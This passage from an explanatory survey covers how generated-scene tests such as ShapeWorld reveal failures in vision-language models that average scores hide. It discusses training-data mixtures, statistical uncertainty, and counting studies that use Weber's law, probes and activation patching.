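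The other response is to fine-tune a pretrained model on generated data, as Pearson and colleagues did in *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (2025). They report that vision-language models fine-tuned on fully controlled scenes became better at judging where an object is in an image, including in real photographs, and that the balance and quality of the scenes mattered more than their number. This kind of fine-tuning shows what a model learns from a known set of examples, but it doesn't remove what the model learned before. If the model recognises a red cube that the generator withheld, it may have worked out the combination or may have learned about red cubes in pretraining.

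## Failures that one average score hides

FiLM averaged 79% on Kuhnle's test scenes but scored far lower on withheld pairings. An average also hides failures in tests without withheld pairings, whenever a model handles some kinds of item much better than others. Kuhnle's unit tests avoid this by giving each kind its own test set.

### Two ways to score 50%

If half of the statements in a test are true, a model that always answers "true" scores 50%, as does one that always answers "false" and, on average, one that guesses. Kuhnle and Copestake could tell these apart in their 2017 experiments because they scored each kind of true and false statement separately. In their simplest test, on scenes with one object, the text-only baseline scored 51%. It got 90% to 100% of the true statements right but only 6% to 8% of the false ones, so it answered "true" almost every time.

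They did the same for statements such as "A red circle is to the left of a cyan semicircle", which the program made false by swapping the direction or changing the description of one object. The table shows results on new scenes of the same kind as those in training. It compares a text-only baseline, a simple model that multiplies a summary of the image by a summary of the sentence, and a co-attention model that combines the image with the individual words, the phrases and the whole sentence.

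| Kind of statement | Text only | Simple model | Co-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 57% | 63% |
| True, without general words such as "shape" | 85% | 45% | 83% |
| True, with only general words | 95% | 4% | 60% |
| False, direction swapped | 11% | 98% | 36% |
| False, first object changed | 13% | 87% | 69% |
| False, second object changed | 15% | 88% | 69% |

The first two models are five points apart overall, but the text-only model mostly answers "true" and the simple model mostly answers "false".

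The co-attention model averaged 63%, but the breakdown suggests it made little progress on spatial language. It rejected 69% of the statements with a wrong object and only 36% of those with a wrong direction, where "left" should have been "right" or "above" should have been "below". It accepted the other 64%, compared with 60% to 83% of the true statements. The direction hardly affected its answers, so its lead over the other two models came mainly from recognising objects.

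### Four models with similar CLEVR scores

In the thesis, Kuhnle compared four newer models, published between 2016 and 2018:

- Stacked attention weights the regions of the image by their relevance to the sentence, twice in a row.
- The relation network processes every pair of image regions together with the sentence.
- The multimodal core attaches the sentence to each image region and processes each region separately.
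- FiLM uses the sentence to scale and shift its representation of the image.

The baseline summarises the image and the sentence separately and joins the two summaries only at the end.

The published versions of these models also differ in many small settings. When Kuhnle ran them on CLEVR with roughly their original settings and image features from a pretrained network, FiLM reached 96%. Stacked attention and the relation network did no better than the baseline's 56%, far below their published scores. Kuhnle therefore gave all the models nearly identical parts for processing the image and the sentence and for choosing the answer, so that they differed mainly in how they combined image and sentence. All four then scored between 83% and 88%.

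On ShapeWorld, Kuhnle trained each model from scratch on one kind of statement at a time and averaged three training runs.

| Example statement | Stacked attention | Multimodal core | Relation network | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a red square. | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| A square exists besides a green shape. | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| At most four red shapes are squares. | 84% | 89–90% | 89–90% | 89–90% |
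| A square is the same colour as a circle. | 72–76% | 72–76% | 91% | 72–76% |
| A square is darker than a green circle. | 86–89% | 93–94% | 93–94% | 86–89% |
| The left square is red. | near baseline | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| The leftmost square is red. | just above baseline | 85% | 97% | 97% |
| A square is to the left of a circle. | near baseline | near baseline | 74% | 77% |

The four models are indistinguishable on the first two kinds of statement. On statements like "The left square is red", two have almost solved the task, one is halfway to solving it, and stacked attention does about as well as a model with no special mechanism for combining image and sentence. The relation network is far ahead on "same" and "different", but FiLM leads slightly on the last kind.

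Which model scores higher on a mixed test therefore depends on the mix. Suppose a test combines statements like the last one in the table, on which FiLM scores 77% and the relation network 74%, with statements about "same" and "different", on which FiLM scores about 74% and the relation network about 91%. If the two kinds are equally common, the relation network wins by 82.5% to 75.5%. If 90% of the statements are of the first kind, FiLM wins by 76.7% to 75.7%. At 85% they tie, and someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the models had the same strengths.

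### Finding the cause of a difference

The spatial results surprised Kuhnle because the models had seemed to handle phrases such as "left of" in CLEVR. In *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2019) looked for the cause by adding and removing parts of the models.

All the models first turn the image into an 8 × 8 grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers. The relation network and FiLM then add each cell's horizontal and vertical position to its list. This coordinate map is a minor detail of both designs. Kuhnle and Copestake removed it from these two models and added it to the others.

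Adding the map raised the multimodal core to the level of the relation network, and removing it lowered the relation network to the level of the unmodified multimodal core. The relation network differs from the multimodal core mainly in processing pairs of regions, which its designers intended to help with relations. Processing pairs made no difference on these statements, but it roughly doubled the training time. With the map, stacked attention improved a lot on "The left square is red", reaching 91%, but did not improve on "A square is to the left of a circle".

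The map doesn't explain every result in the table. FiLM also has the map, but it scored only 72% to 76% on "same" and "different", where the relation network reached 91%. Kuhnle and Copestake ran their ablation only on spatial statements, so comparing pairs of regions may still explain the relation network's higher score on "same" and "different".

FiLM's scores barely changed without the map. Each layer combines a cell with its immediate neighbours, so after four layers a cell can hold information from up to four steps away, and objects at opposite ends of the grid can both affect a cell in the middle. Adding such layers to the multimodal core didn't help by itself. When Kuhnle and Copestake also added FiLM's scaling and shifting of features according to the sentence, the core scored about four points higher on the hardest spatial statements than it had with the map. After the same changes,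 even the baseline came close to FiLM, scoring 93% on "The left square is red", provided that it combined image and sentence early.

No model reached 80% on statements like "A square is to the left of a circle", and Kuhnle and Copestake found the main reason by splitting this set once more. FiLM scored 95% on statements that mention only colours, such as "A red shape is above a blue shape", but about 66% on statements that mention only shapes, such as "A square is above a circle". The relation is the same in both, so FiLM had mostly learned "above" but had trouble with sentences that mention two different shapes.

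The same weakness appeared on statements without any spatial relation. FiLM averaged 87% on statements like "A square exists besides a green shape", with 100% on those that mention only colours, 75% on those that mention only shapes, and intermediate scores on the rest. The generator treats shapes and colours alike, so an uneven mix can't be the cause, and forbidding overlap removed only part of the gap on similar statements. A tester who saw only the spatial results would probably have blamed the low score on spatial reasoning.

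### What else is in the training data

CLEVR mixes all its kinds of question in training, whereas Kuhnle trained the models on one kind of statement at a time. The low scores on some ShapeWorld statements could therefore come from the missing variety, not from the models' designs. Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018), in *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, tested this on FiLM with close to its original settings. They first trained it on each kind of statement separately:

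| Kind of statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existence | 100.0% |
| Two existence claims joined by "and", "or" or "if" | 99.9% |
| Numbers | 99.6% |
| Fractions, such as "half" and "all" | 97.7% |
| Left, right, above and below, with only two objects in the scene | 85.1% |
| Relations of all kinds, with more objects | 50.6% |
| "The left circle is blue" and similar | 52.9% |
| "The lowermost yellow shape is a circle" and similar | 50.8% |

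FiLM's average is about 80%, but only its result for two-object scenes is near that figure. It solved four kinds of statement and learned practically nothing about three.

It didn't fail on relations because the task was beyond it. When Kuhnle and colleagues added the easy two-object scenes to the training data in roughly equal numbers, accuracy on the full relational statements rose from chance to about 95%. The result was fragile:

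| Training data | Accuracy on relational statements |
|---|---|
| Relational statements only | 51% |
| Balanced mix with two-object scenes | about 95% |
| 45% two-object scenes | chance |
| 60% two-object scenes | chance |
| Two-object scenes first, then relational statements only | about 95% |

Training on the mix also failed when the relational statements included negated ones, while training on the easy scenes first worked again. The model trained on easy scenes first had 100,000 extra training steps, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but it surpassed its score on the easy scenes within 20,000 to 40,000 steps of starting on the hard statements.

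Results were similar for broader mixtures. FiLM learned any one of the three difficult kinds when Kuhnle and colleagues mixed that kind with the four solved ones. It also learned the last two kinds in the first table together, but it failed on most mixtures with two or more difficult kinds.

Kuhnle and colleagues take these results as evidence against the common assumption that a model will pick up all the necessary abilities from one large and varied dataset. The results show that a model can fail to learn one part of a mixture while learning the rest. They don't show that large mixed datasets fail in general, because they come from a single small model and some of the mixtures did work. An average score would hide this kind of failure. If relational statements made up a tenth of a test, and a model scored 99% on everything else and 50% on them, its total would be 94%. On CLEVR, that score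 would have suggested that the task was nearly solved and the model needed only a little tuning.

A tester can train a model on a mixture of items and still test each kind separately. The reason to train on one kind alone is to find out whether a model can learn that kind without help from easier examples.

Other settings mattered as much as the mix. With overlaps of up to 25%, FiLM still solved existence statements, but its score on numbers fell from nearly 100% to 55%. Limiting the overlap to 5% raised it to about 73%. The later thesis experiments used different model settings and a newer version of the generator. In these, FiLM reached about 90% on numbers despite overlaps, and 97% on statements like "The left circle is blue", where it had been at chance in 2018. Kuhnle therefore warns against reading any of these figures as absolute scores, since they are comparable only with results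 from the same set-up.

### How many items and how many runs

A difference between two scores can also be luck. If a model answers a fraction p of all possible items correctly, its score on n randomly generated items varies around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of an accuracy score is largest when the model's true accuracy, p, is 0.5. At that accuracy, it is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points, on 10,000 items and 5 points on 100. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of p, so a model that guesses at random between two answers will usually score between 49% and 51% on 10,000 items, and between 40% and 60% on 100.

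On Kuhnle's sets of 10,000 items, FiLM scored 77% on explicit spatial statements and the relation network scored 74%. The standard error of that difference is 0.6 points, so the lead is about five standard errors. Splitting a test into finer categories leaves fewer items in each, which makes the scores less precise. In the set with "and", "or" and "if", 4% of the statements, or about 400 items, mentioned only shapes. FiLM scored 58% on these, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Generating more items of that kind would reduce the error.

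The formula assumes the items are independent. CLEVR asks ten questions about each image, so a model that misreads one image may get several answers wrong. Its 150,000 validation questions about 15,000 images therefore contain less information than 150,000 questions about separate images would.

More test items can't remove the variation between training runs. Before training, a program fills a network with random numbers, and during training it presents the examples in a random order, so two runs with identical settings produce two different networks. A large test set measures one of these networks very precisely but provides no information about the others. If the true accuracies of different runs vary with a standard deviation σ, the variance of a score from a single run is

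σ² + p(1 − p)/n.

If a model's mean accuracy is 50% and its accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard deviation of its score on a 100-item test is 5.8 points. With 10,000 items it is 3.04, and with infinitely many it is still 3. Only repeated training runs can reduce the uncertainty that remains.

Most of Kuhnle's models varied little across their three runs. The exception was the relation network, which didn't reliably learn scenes with a single object in 100,000 steps, though these should have been the easiest. Three runs can also be too few to show that a model sometimes succeeds. MAC learned the hardest version of SQOOP in three of fifteen runs. If its chance of success is one in five, as this suggests, three runs will all fail 51% of the time (0.8³), and the tester will conclude that MAC can't do the task.

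A jump from chance to 95% accuracy after a small change in the proportions of a training mixture could come from the new proportions or from a lucky run, and it takes several runs at each proportion to tell which. Kuhnle and colleagues suggest that some of the instability researchers blame on random starting values may instead come from the make-up of the training data.

When a company has already trained a vision-language model, testers have only one network to evaluate. Its score on a large test set measures that network's performance well, which is usually what users care about. The score is much weaker evidence about the design, since another training run with the same design might have turned out differently.

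### Close scores among recent models

Recent models can still have nearly equal average scores on generated tasks but differ on particular types of task. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solve Vision with Code*, gave AI agents an image and an instruction, and had them write a program that draws a video of the solution, such as a path through a grid. Claude Code scored 0.894 out of 1 on average and Gemini CLI scored 0.893. Gemini CLI led 0.887 to 0.828 on tasks that required inferring a rule, and Claude Code led 0.901 to 0.816 on spatial tasks.

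These differences are less certain than those between Kuhnle's models because the test has only five items for each of its 100 kinds of task. At most 85 items count towards the spatial score, so the standard error of the difference could be about 5 points, and a gap of 8.5 points may be partly chance. A few gaps are too large to explain by chance, such as on a task about the structure of a scene, where Claude Code scored 0.003 and Gemini CLI 0.770.

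In *ComplexityWorld*, by Pan, Li and Tang (2026), models solve generated puzzles that appear as maps, diagrams or boards, and a program checks whether each solution satisfies every rule. Qwen3.7-Plus solved 39.5% of the 390 puzzles. It solved between 51% and 60% in three of the eight groups, such as finding routes, but only 3.3%, or one in thirty, in the group that includes colouring a map so that neighbouring regions differ. Since each type of puzzle has ten items, that group must have at least thirty. A model that solved 39.5% of every group would have solved about twelve in every thirty.

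A model's average score can even rise while a specific weakness gets worse. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) used controlled tests to examine variants of CLIP trained to handle combinations of objects, attributes and relations. All the variants beat the original CLIP on existing benchmarks for this ability. The variant with the highest benchmark score recognised individual parts better, but its gap between recognising parts and combining them was wider than CLIP's. Some variants with lower benchmark scores had a narrower gap than CLIP.

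## Varying one quantity to find out how a model counts

Scoring a model separately on each kind of statement shows what it gets wrong. To learn how it arrives at its answers, a tester can keep the kind of scene and the statement fixed and change one property in small steps. The method comes from psychophysics, the part of psychology that measures how people's judgments change with a physical quantity, such as an object's weight. Psychologists compare people's errors with the errors that each possible mechanism would produce. The same comparison works for neural networks, and a generator makes it easy because it can supply, for example, a thousand scenes with exactly seven red shapes and eight blue ones.

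### Two ways to check "most"

Kuhnle and Copestake applied this method to FiLM in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models* (2018). There are at least two ways to check whether most squares in a scene are red:

- Estimating: judge roughly how many squares are red and how many aren't, then compare the two numbers.
- Pairing: match each red square with one that isn't red until one group runs out, then check whether the leftover squares are red.

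Estimating the two numbers and pairing off the squares both give the right answer if carried out perfectly, but they tend to go wrong in different scenes. Estimating gets harder as the two numbers get closer, while the position of the squares shouldn't matter. Pairing is easy if each red square sits next to a blue one and hard if all the red squares are on one side of the image. A tester can therefore vary the ratio and the arrangement separately and see which of them affects accuracy.

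Pietroski and colleagues did this with people in 2009. They showed participants yellow and blue dots for 200 milliseconds, too short a time for counting. People estimated by default, even in some situations where another strategy would have worked better. A neural network might behave differently, since training adjusts it toward whatever strategy does well on the task.

### Weber's law

Under Weber's law, how easily one can tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Telling 10 dots from 20 is about as easy as telling 50 from 100, and much easier than telling 50 from 60.

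A simple model of estimation has this property. Suppose that someone's estimate of n objects varies around n with a standard deviation of w × n, so that larger numbers give proportionally vaguer estimates. The chance of correctly judging that m objects are more than n is then

Φ((m − n) / (w√(n² + m²))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Doubling both m and n leaves the result unchanged.

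Psychologists usually describe a person's precision by the Weber fraction, the ratio at which the person is right 75% of the time. The adult average is often given as 1.14, or 8 to 7. This corresponds to w = 0.14 in the formula, since 1/(0.14 × √113) is about 0.67 and Φ(0.67) is about 0.75.

### FiLM's errors

According to Kuhnle's thesis, one version of FiLM learned from about 500,000 ShapeWorld items with all kinds of statement about numbers and fractions, and another only from statements with "more than half" and "less than half". They scored 98.9% and 99.4% respectively on new items of the same kind. The objects didn't overlap, because in a trial with overlaps FiLM had shown no clear improvement after 50,000 training steps.

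The test scenes were more specialised than the training scenes. Each contained up to 15 objects in two groups that differed only in colour or only in shape, with a ratio between 1:2 and 7:8. The statement was always of the form "More than half the shapes are red" or "Less than half the shapes are red". The program placed the objects at random, in mixed pairs, or with the two groups on opposite sides of the image. The table shows the accuracy of the version trained on all the statements. An added row shows the accuracy that the formula gives for a Weber fraction of 1.11.

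| Arrangement | 1:2 | 2:3 | 3:4 | 4:5 | 5:6 | 6:7 | 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 91% | 88% | 85% |
| Mixed pairs | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| Opposite sides | 100% | 99% | 92% | 90% | 81% | 77% | 72% |
| Formula, Weber fraction 1.11 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 92% | 88% | 84% | 80% |

Accuracy falls smoothly as the numbers get closer, as it would if the model were estimating. Kuhnle then tested closer ratios, up to 10:11, and found Weber fractions of about 1.11 for the first two arrangements and 1.16 for the third. The human average is 1.14, between these two values.

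The model doesn't seem to pair objects. Its score didn't improve when the objects were placed in mixed pairs, which should have made pairing easy. Putting the groups on opposite sides lowered the score at 7:8 by 13 points, about seven standard errors with 1,024 items per cell. But the version trained only on "half" statements lost much less, averaging 91% over all ratios with this arrangement and 92% with random placement.

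FiLM could also have compared the areas covered by the two groups instead of their numbers. Kuhnle tested this by shrinking the objects in the more numerous group so that both groups covered the same area on average. Accuracy hardly changed (93% instead of 92% for random placement), but it fell by about three points at the closest ratios, so FiLM may have used area as an additional cue.

Another possible explanation is that close ratios were rare in training. Kuhnle argues that this would have caused a more sudden drop, and a larger one for the version trained on all the statements, because only about 8% of its training statements were about halves. Neither happened. Kuhnle concludes that FiLM learned something like the approximate number system, which people and many animals use to estimate quantities, and that arrangement and area influence it slightly.

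FiLM's results are strong evidence against exact counting, since a model that counted exactly would be right at every ratio, but they are weaker evidence for Weber's law. In all the scenes with ratios from 4:5 to 7:8, the two quantities differ by one object while the total rises from 9 to 15, so the closer ratios also have more objects. If FiLM misread an object now and then, its accuracy would fall here too. Comparing scenes that have 3 objects of one kind and 4 of the other with scenes that have 6 and 8 could separate the two explanations. Weber's law implies equal accuracy, whereas occasional misreading would make 6 against 8 easier, because the difference doubles while the errors partly cancel. Kuhnle's published scores pool these scenes, so they don't allow this comparison.

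### Naming the number

Vision-language models usually face a harder task, which is to say exactly how many objects there are. The accuracy curve again depends on the mechanism:

| How the model gets its answer | Accuracy as the number of objects rises |
|---|---|
| counts one by one without mistakes | stays at 100% |
| estimates, with errors in proportion to the number | falls smoothly |
| has learned a separate answer for each number it met in training | stays high up to the largest of these numbers, then drops to about 0% |

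Someone who estimated with the human Weber fraction and rounded to the nearest whole number would give the correct number for 10 objects 28% of the time, for 20 objects 14% of the time and for 60 objects 5% of the time. People can also recognise up to about four objects at a glance, almost without error, which psychologists call subitizing.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, varied the number of shape types in an image from one to three, using triangles, squares and circles. An image has 1 to 20 shapes of each type it includes, all the same size and not overlapping. A model has to count the shapes of each type, and its accuracy is the share of these counts that are right.

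| Model | One type | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 54% | 30% |
| GLM 4.5V | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Ernie 4.5 | 52% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 39% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 33% | 25% |
| Kimi VL | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 21% | 22% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models count reliably when there is one type of shape and fail when there are several. But the best score with one type was only 60%, although the better models were usually close, with an average error of about 4% of the true number. Part of the drop with several types may come from the larger number of objects, since images with three types have about 31 on average, compared with 10 or 11 for one type. Dividing a fixed total of, say, 18 objects into one, two or three types would separate the effect of the number of types from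 the effect of the total.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) started from images of up to 50 black circles on white and changed one property at a time, leaving the objects where they were. Cross-hatching the objects raised the average error from between 7% and 17% of the true number to between 36% and 80%, depending on the model. Since the number and positions of the objects stayed the same, the extra errors probably arose in recognising the objects.

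They also sorted the results by the number of objects. If a model's estimates follow Weber's law, its errors grow in proportion to that number, so its relative error should stay roughly constant. On images with coloured backgrounds, the relative error of Qwen2.5-VL 7B rose from 4% for fewer than 10 objects to 45% for 40 to 50, and that of Kimi-VL rose from 2% to 20%. Both models were therefore less accurate on large numbers than a Weber's law estimator that matched them on small numbers would be.

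### Separating number from area

In most pictures, more objects cover more area, so a model could use the area to guess the number. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 10,800 generated images of 1 to 100 objects. In the baseline images, every object is the same size. In another set, the total area is fixed, so the objects shrink as their number grows. In a third, the outline around the objects has a roughly fixed length, so they become more crowded.

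The study tested seven open models: CLIP, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision, two sizes of InternVL3 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The four best models averaged 77.8% on the baseline images, 79.1% with a fixed total area and 77.7% with a fixed outline, so they weren't simply relying on area or spread.

The best model, Qwen3-VL 8B, scored 84% overall, but this doesn't measure exact counting. The models chose from a list of options, and the guessing rate of 8.3% implies twelve options, presumably the twelve numbers used in the images: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100. A model needs only a rough estimate to tell 46 from 74.

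The two InternVL3 models use the same kind of vision component, but the smaller one's language model has about 0.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The smaller model scored 15.6% and the larger one 77.2%. This suggests that the smaller model's errors came mostly from how it used the visual information.

### A model that couldn't get past 49

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, investigated at what stage these models lose the count. They trained a small vision-language model from scratch to count the black stones in images of 19 × 19 Go boards. The boards also contained white stones, and the numbers of black and white stones could differ by up to 30, so the total number of stones was a poor guide to the number of black ones.

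The model first learned to count characters in text, up to 99. It then learned to count black stones, but only up to 49, while continuing to practise on text. If it had connected the two skills, it could have used the number words it knew from text to count boards with more than 49 stones.

| Number to count | Characters in text | Stones in images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 100% | 100% |
| 50–99 | 100% | 0% |
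| 100–120 | fails | 0% |

The curve shows that the small model had learned a separate answer for each number. When shown more than 49 stones, it usually answered 49 or a small number such as 5 or 6, or gave no answer. FiLM's accuracy declined smoothly, even past 15 objects, the most it had seen in training. But FiLM only had to judge statements about halves as true or false, however many objects there were, whereas the small model needed answers it had never given for an image.

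The sudden drop at exactly 50 may be partly due to how the model writes numbers. It produces them digit by digit, and in training, a two-digit answer about an image always began with 1, 2, 3 or 4. An answer of 5 could be the start of a number in the fifties that the model failed to complete. If Pang and colleagues had trained the model on images with at most 45 stones, they could have tested whether it still counted 46 to 49 correctly.

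### What a probe can show

Pang and colleagues used a probe to find out whether the model had registered the stones it failed to count. A probe is a small, simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, the lists of numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe can predict something from these states, such as whether a black stone is at a certain place on the board, the states contain that information.

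The researchers' probe checked each of the 361 places on the board separately, and they added up the stones it found. They trained it only on boards with up to 49 black stones, yet the total was right on boards with up to 120. The image-processing part of the model had therefore encoded all the stones, even on boards where the model's answer was always wrong.

But this doesn't show that the model had the total, because the researchers did the adding. In another test, Pang and colleagues trained the model to judge whether an image and a string of characters contained the same number of items, again with at most 49 stones. Its accuracy stayed above 70% on boards with 50 to 99 stones, where guessing gives 50%, so some information about larger quantities reached the part of the model that produces the answer. With 100 or more stones, it did no better than guessing.

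A probe also can't show whether a model uses the information. Pang and colleagues tested this on boards that the model could count, by hiding the internal representations of a few stones that the probe had found. The model's answer almost always fell by exactly the number of stones hidden when they hid up to three, and did so about three times in four when they hid five. The model's count therefore depended on the same representations that the probe used, at least for counts up to 49.

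Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL 32B, a much larger pretrained model, on 6 × 6 boards with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy fell sharply above 5 stones and was close to zero by 15, while the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The model's errors were widely scattered, as an estimator's would be, instead of clustering at one number.

### The right number in the wrong direction

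El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, also found that internal states contain the right number when the answer is wrong. They tested InternVL2 1B and 4B and Qwen3-VL 2B and 8B on generated images with one to nine objects. The InternVL2 models gave the right number for 24% to 43% of the images, depending on the model and the image set, and the Qwen models for 61% to 92%. Most types of probe recovered the true number from the internal states with a score above 80%.

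El-Shangiti and colleagues trained two probes on the same internal states, one to predict the true number and the other to predict the model's answer. Each probe finds directions in the space of internal states that vary with the number, such as one along which the states for "six" lie further out than those for "five". The two probes relied on largely different directions, and the probe for the true number reached its best scores in earlier layers than the probe for the answer. They infer that the model registers the right number, but that this number is only loosely connected to its answer.

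In one of the models, InternVL2 1B, the researchers also changed the internal states directly. They used the probe to find the direction from the model's answer towards the true number, and pushed each state that way. On one set of images, this raised accuracy from about 27% to 46%, while pushing in random directions didn't help, so the probe's directions do affect the answer. But the researchers had to know the true number to choose the direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have found that direction alone.

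A third type of probe, which predicted whether the model's answer was wrong, was more practical. When it flagged an answer, the researchers told the model the answer was wrong and asked again, which raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average.

### Can the probe do the counting itself?

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, object that probes are unreliable on such simple images. They report that a linear probe can reach over 99% accuracy before the model has processed the image at all. For example, if all the dots are black and the same size, each darkens the image by the same amount, so a probe can get the number by adding up the darkness of the pixels, even if the model has no notion of number.

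The objection applies most clearly to Fu and colleagues, who reported that number could be read from the early layers of the vision component. They trained their probe on solid dots of one size, so it could have used total area instead of number. Their other image sets were designed to rule out area as an explanation of the models' answers. The objection applies less to Pang and colleagues' probe, which detects single stones and has to distinguish black from white. Still, a simple probe's ability to find a black stone on a clean board reveals little about the model, and the experiment with hidden stones is better evidence.

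Che and colleagues used activation patching, which doesn't require a probe. They made pairs of images that differed only in the number of dots, such as three and five. They recorded the model's internal states for the image with five dots, ran the model on the image with three, and replaced some of its states with the recorded ones. If the answer changed from 3 to 5, the replaced states carried the number that the model used.

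In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, replacing the image's states reliably changed the answer up to about layer 15. After that, the number was increasingly stored in the state at the last position of the question, just before the answer, and replacing that state had the greatest effect at layer 23. The correct number became the model's top choice only in the last two layers, 27 and 28. These results show where the model moves the number from the image to the text, but only for small numbers of dots.

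The models counted poorly even on images with at most 10 black dots. Qwen2.5-VL 7B was right 76% of the time, Qwen3-VL 8B 73% and LLaVA-1.5 7B 24%. Qwen2.5-VL was within one of the right number 96% of the time. Qwen3-VL did better on realistic images of everyday objects, getting 89% right, so simple dots aren't always the easiest things for a pretrained model to count.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used open models, because outsiders can't inspect the internal states of commercial ones. Commercial models' answers can still be tested, and by late 2026 the best models counted far beyond 20. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on generated images with up to 60 dots and on photographs with 8 to 80 objects. They extended the dot test to 200 for the two best models. A model's "range" in the table is the largest number up to which its fitted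 accuracy stayed at 80% or more.

| Model | Up to 60 dots | Range | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 150 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 150 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 20 | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 66% | 3 | 22% |
| Grok 4.5 | 54% | 6 | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 52% | 6 | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 48% | 7 | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 7 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% | 7 | 23% |

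All nine models were nearly perfect up to four dots. The accuracies for dots come from 50 images per model, so they have a standard error of up to 7 points, and some of the ranges are very uncertain. Grok 4.20's range could be anywhere from 3 to 20, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 6 to 50.

Gemini 3.7 Flash can't have been estimating the way people do at a glance, since an estimator with the human Weber fraction would get 60 dots right about one time in twenty. But a perfect score doesn't show whether a model counted step by step, because models that reason before answering still did a little hidden reasoning when Jia and colleagues asked for the number alone. Pang and colleagues had concluded that more training data alone wouldn't close the gap between seeing objects and naming their number. Google has closed most of that gap for plain dots, though the scores don't show whether it did so with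 data or a different design.

To see how models count, Jia and colleagues gave them a tool that puts a numbered tag at any point in the image. Since the program has the position of every dot, it can check each tag and record which dots a model skipped or tagged twice. On the dots, tagging clearly improved the accuracy of only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 36% to 50%, and clearly made four models worse. GPT-5 mini, whose tags were often far from the objects, fell from 48% to 18%. Over the dots and photographs together, it left 79 of every 100 objects untagged, compared with 15 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

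Jia and colleagues also secretly removed a tag, or added one to an untagged object, before returning the image to the model. The models that pointed precisely changed their answers to match the altered tags, so they were reading the number off the tags. This test resembles hiding stones from Pang and colleagues' model, but it works on a commercial model because it changes only the image.

Even the two best models got only about half of the photographs right. The photographs contain more objects on average than the dot images, and the model must also decide what counts as an object when some are partly hidden or cut off at the edge.

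## What a failure on generated scenes shows

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Several of the models that miscounted dots had the right number in their internal states. Conclusions from failures usually rest on an argument like this:

1. The task requires only ability A and the recognition of simple shapes.
2. The model recognises the shapes.
3. The model had adequate training or, if someone else trained it, adequate instructions.
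4. The model fails the task.
5. So the model lacks A.

Kuhnle relies on this argument when he treats any score well below 100% on a unit test as a sign that the model lacks the ability. A generator makes premise 4 easy to establish, since the tester can score the model on thousands of new items. The other premises need separate evidence. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "the model" can mean one trained network or every network of the same design. Researchers have often moved from a claim about one trained network to a claim about the design.

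### Does the model recognise the shapes?

The best of the 2017 ShapeWorld models scored only about 65% on spatial statements. To check whether the models could recognise the objects, Kuhnle and Copestake trained an image-only network to name shapes and colours. It was right about 98% of the time, so they concluded that object recognition was not the problem.

Recognition accuracy of 98% is high enough for that purpose. Suppose a model recognises each of the two objects in a statement 98% of the time, judges the statement correctly whenever it recognises both, and guesses otherwise. It recognises both about 96% of the time, so it should score 0.96 + 0.04/2 = 98%. Recognition errors of this size therefore explain only about 2 of the 35 percentage points between 65% and 100%.

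The control, however, was a separate network trained on labels that named the object, whereas the failing models learned only from "true" or "false" for a whole statement, which is a much weaker signal. The control shows that such a network can learn to recognise the shapes, but not that the failing models had done so. FiLM's later trouble with spatial statements that mention only shapes suggests that they may not have. It would have been better to test the failing models themselves, for instance on statements that a certain shape exists in the same scenes.

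### Same or different

Researchers have tested the argument from failure longest on the question of whether two shapes in a picture are the same. Matthew Ricci, one of those researchers, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that the question seemed a good test because the answer doesn't depend on the objects' features. Two blue triangles are the same, and so are two red circles.

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems. In each, a program generates pictures of irregular closed curves in two categories, and the solver has to find the rule that separates them. In Problem 1, each picture has two curves, which are identical in one category and different in the other. Other rules involve symmetry or whether one shape is inside another.

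Twenty people sorted the pictures one at a time and learned after each whether they had been right. Fleuret and colleagues counted seven correct answers in a row as success and 35 pictures without such a run as failure. People succeeded in 397 of 460 attempts, after seeing about six pictures on average. The researchers gave the same problems to boosting, a learning method that combines many simple rules, here based on measurements such as the amount of black in a rectangle. With ten pictures per category, it did no better than guessing. With 10,000 pictures, its error rate was below 10% on 11 of the 23 problems and below 25% on another five.

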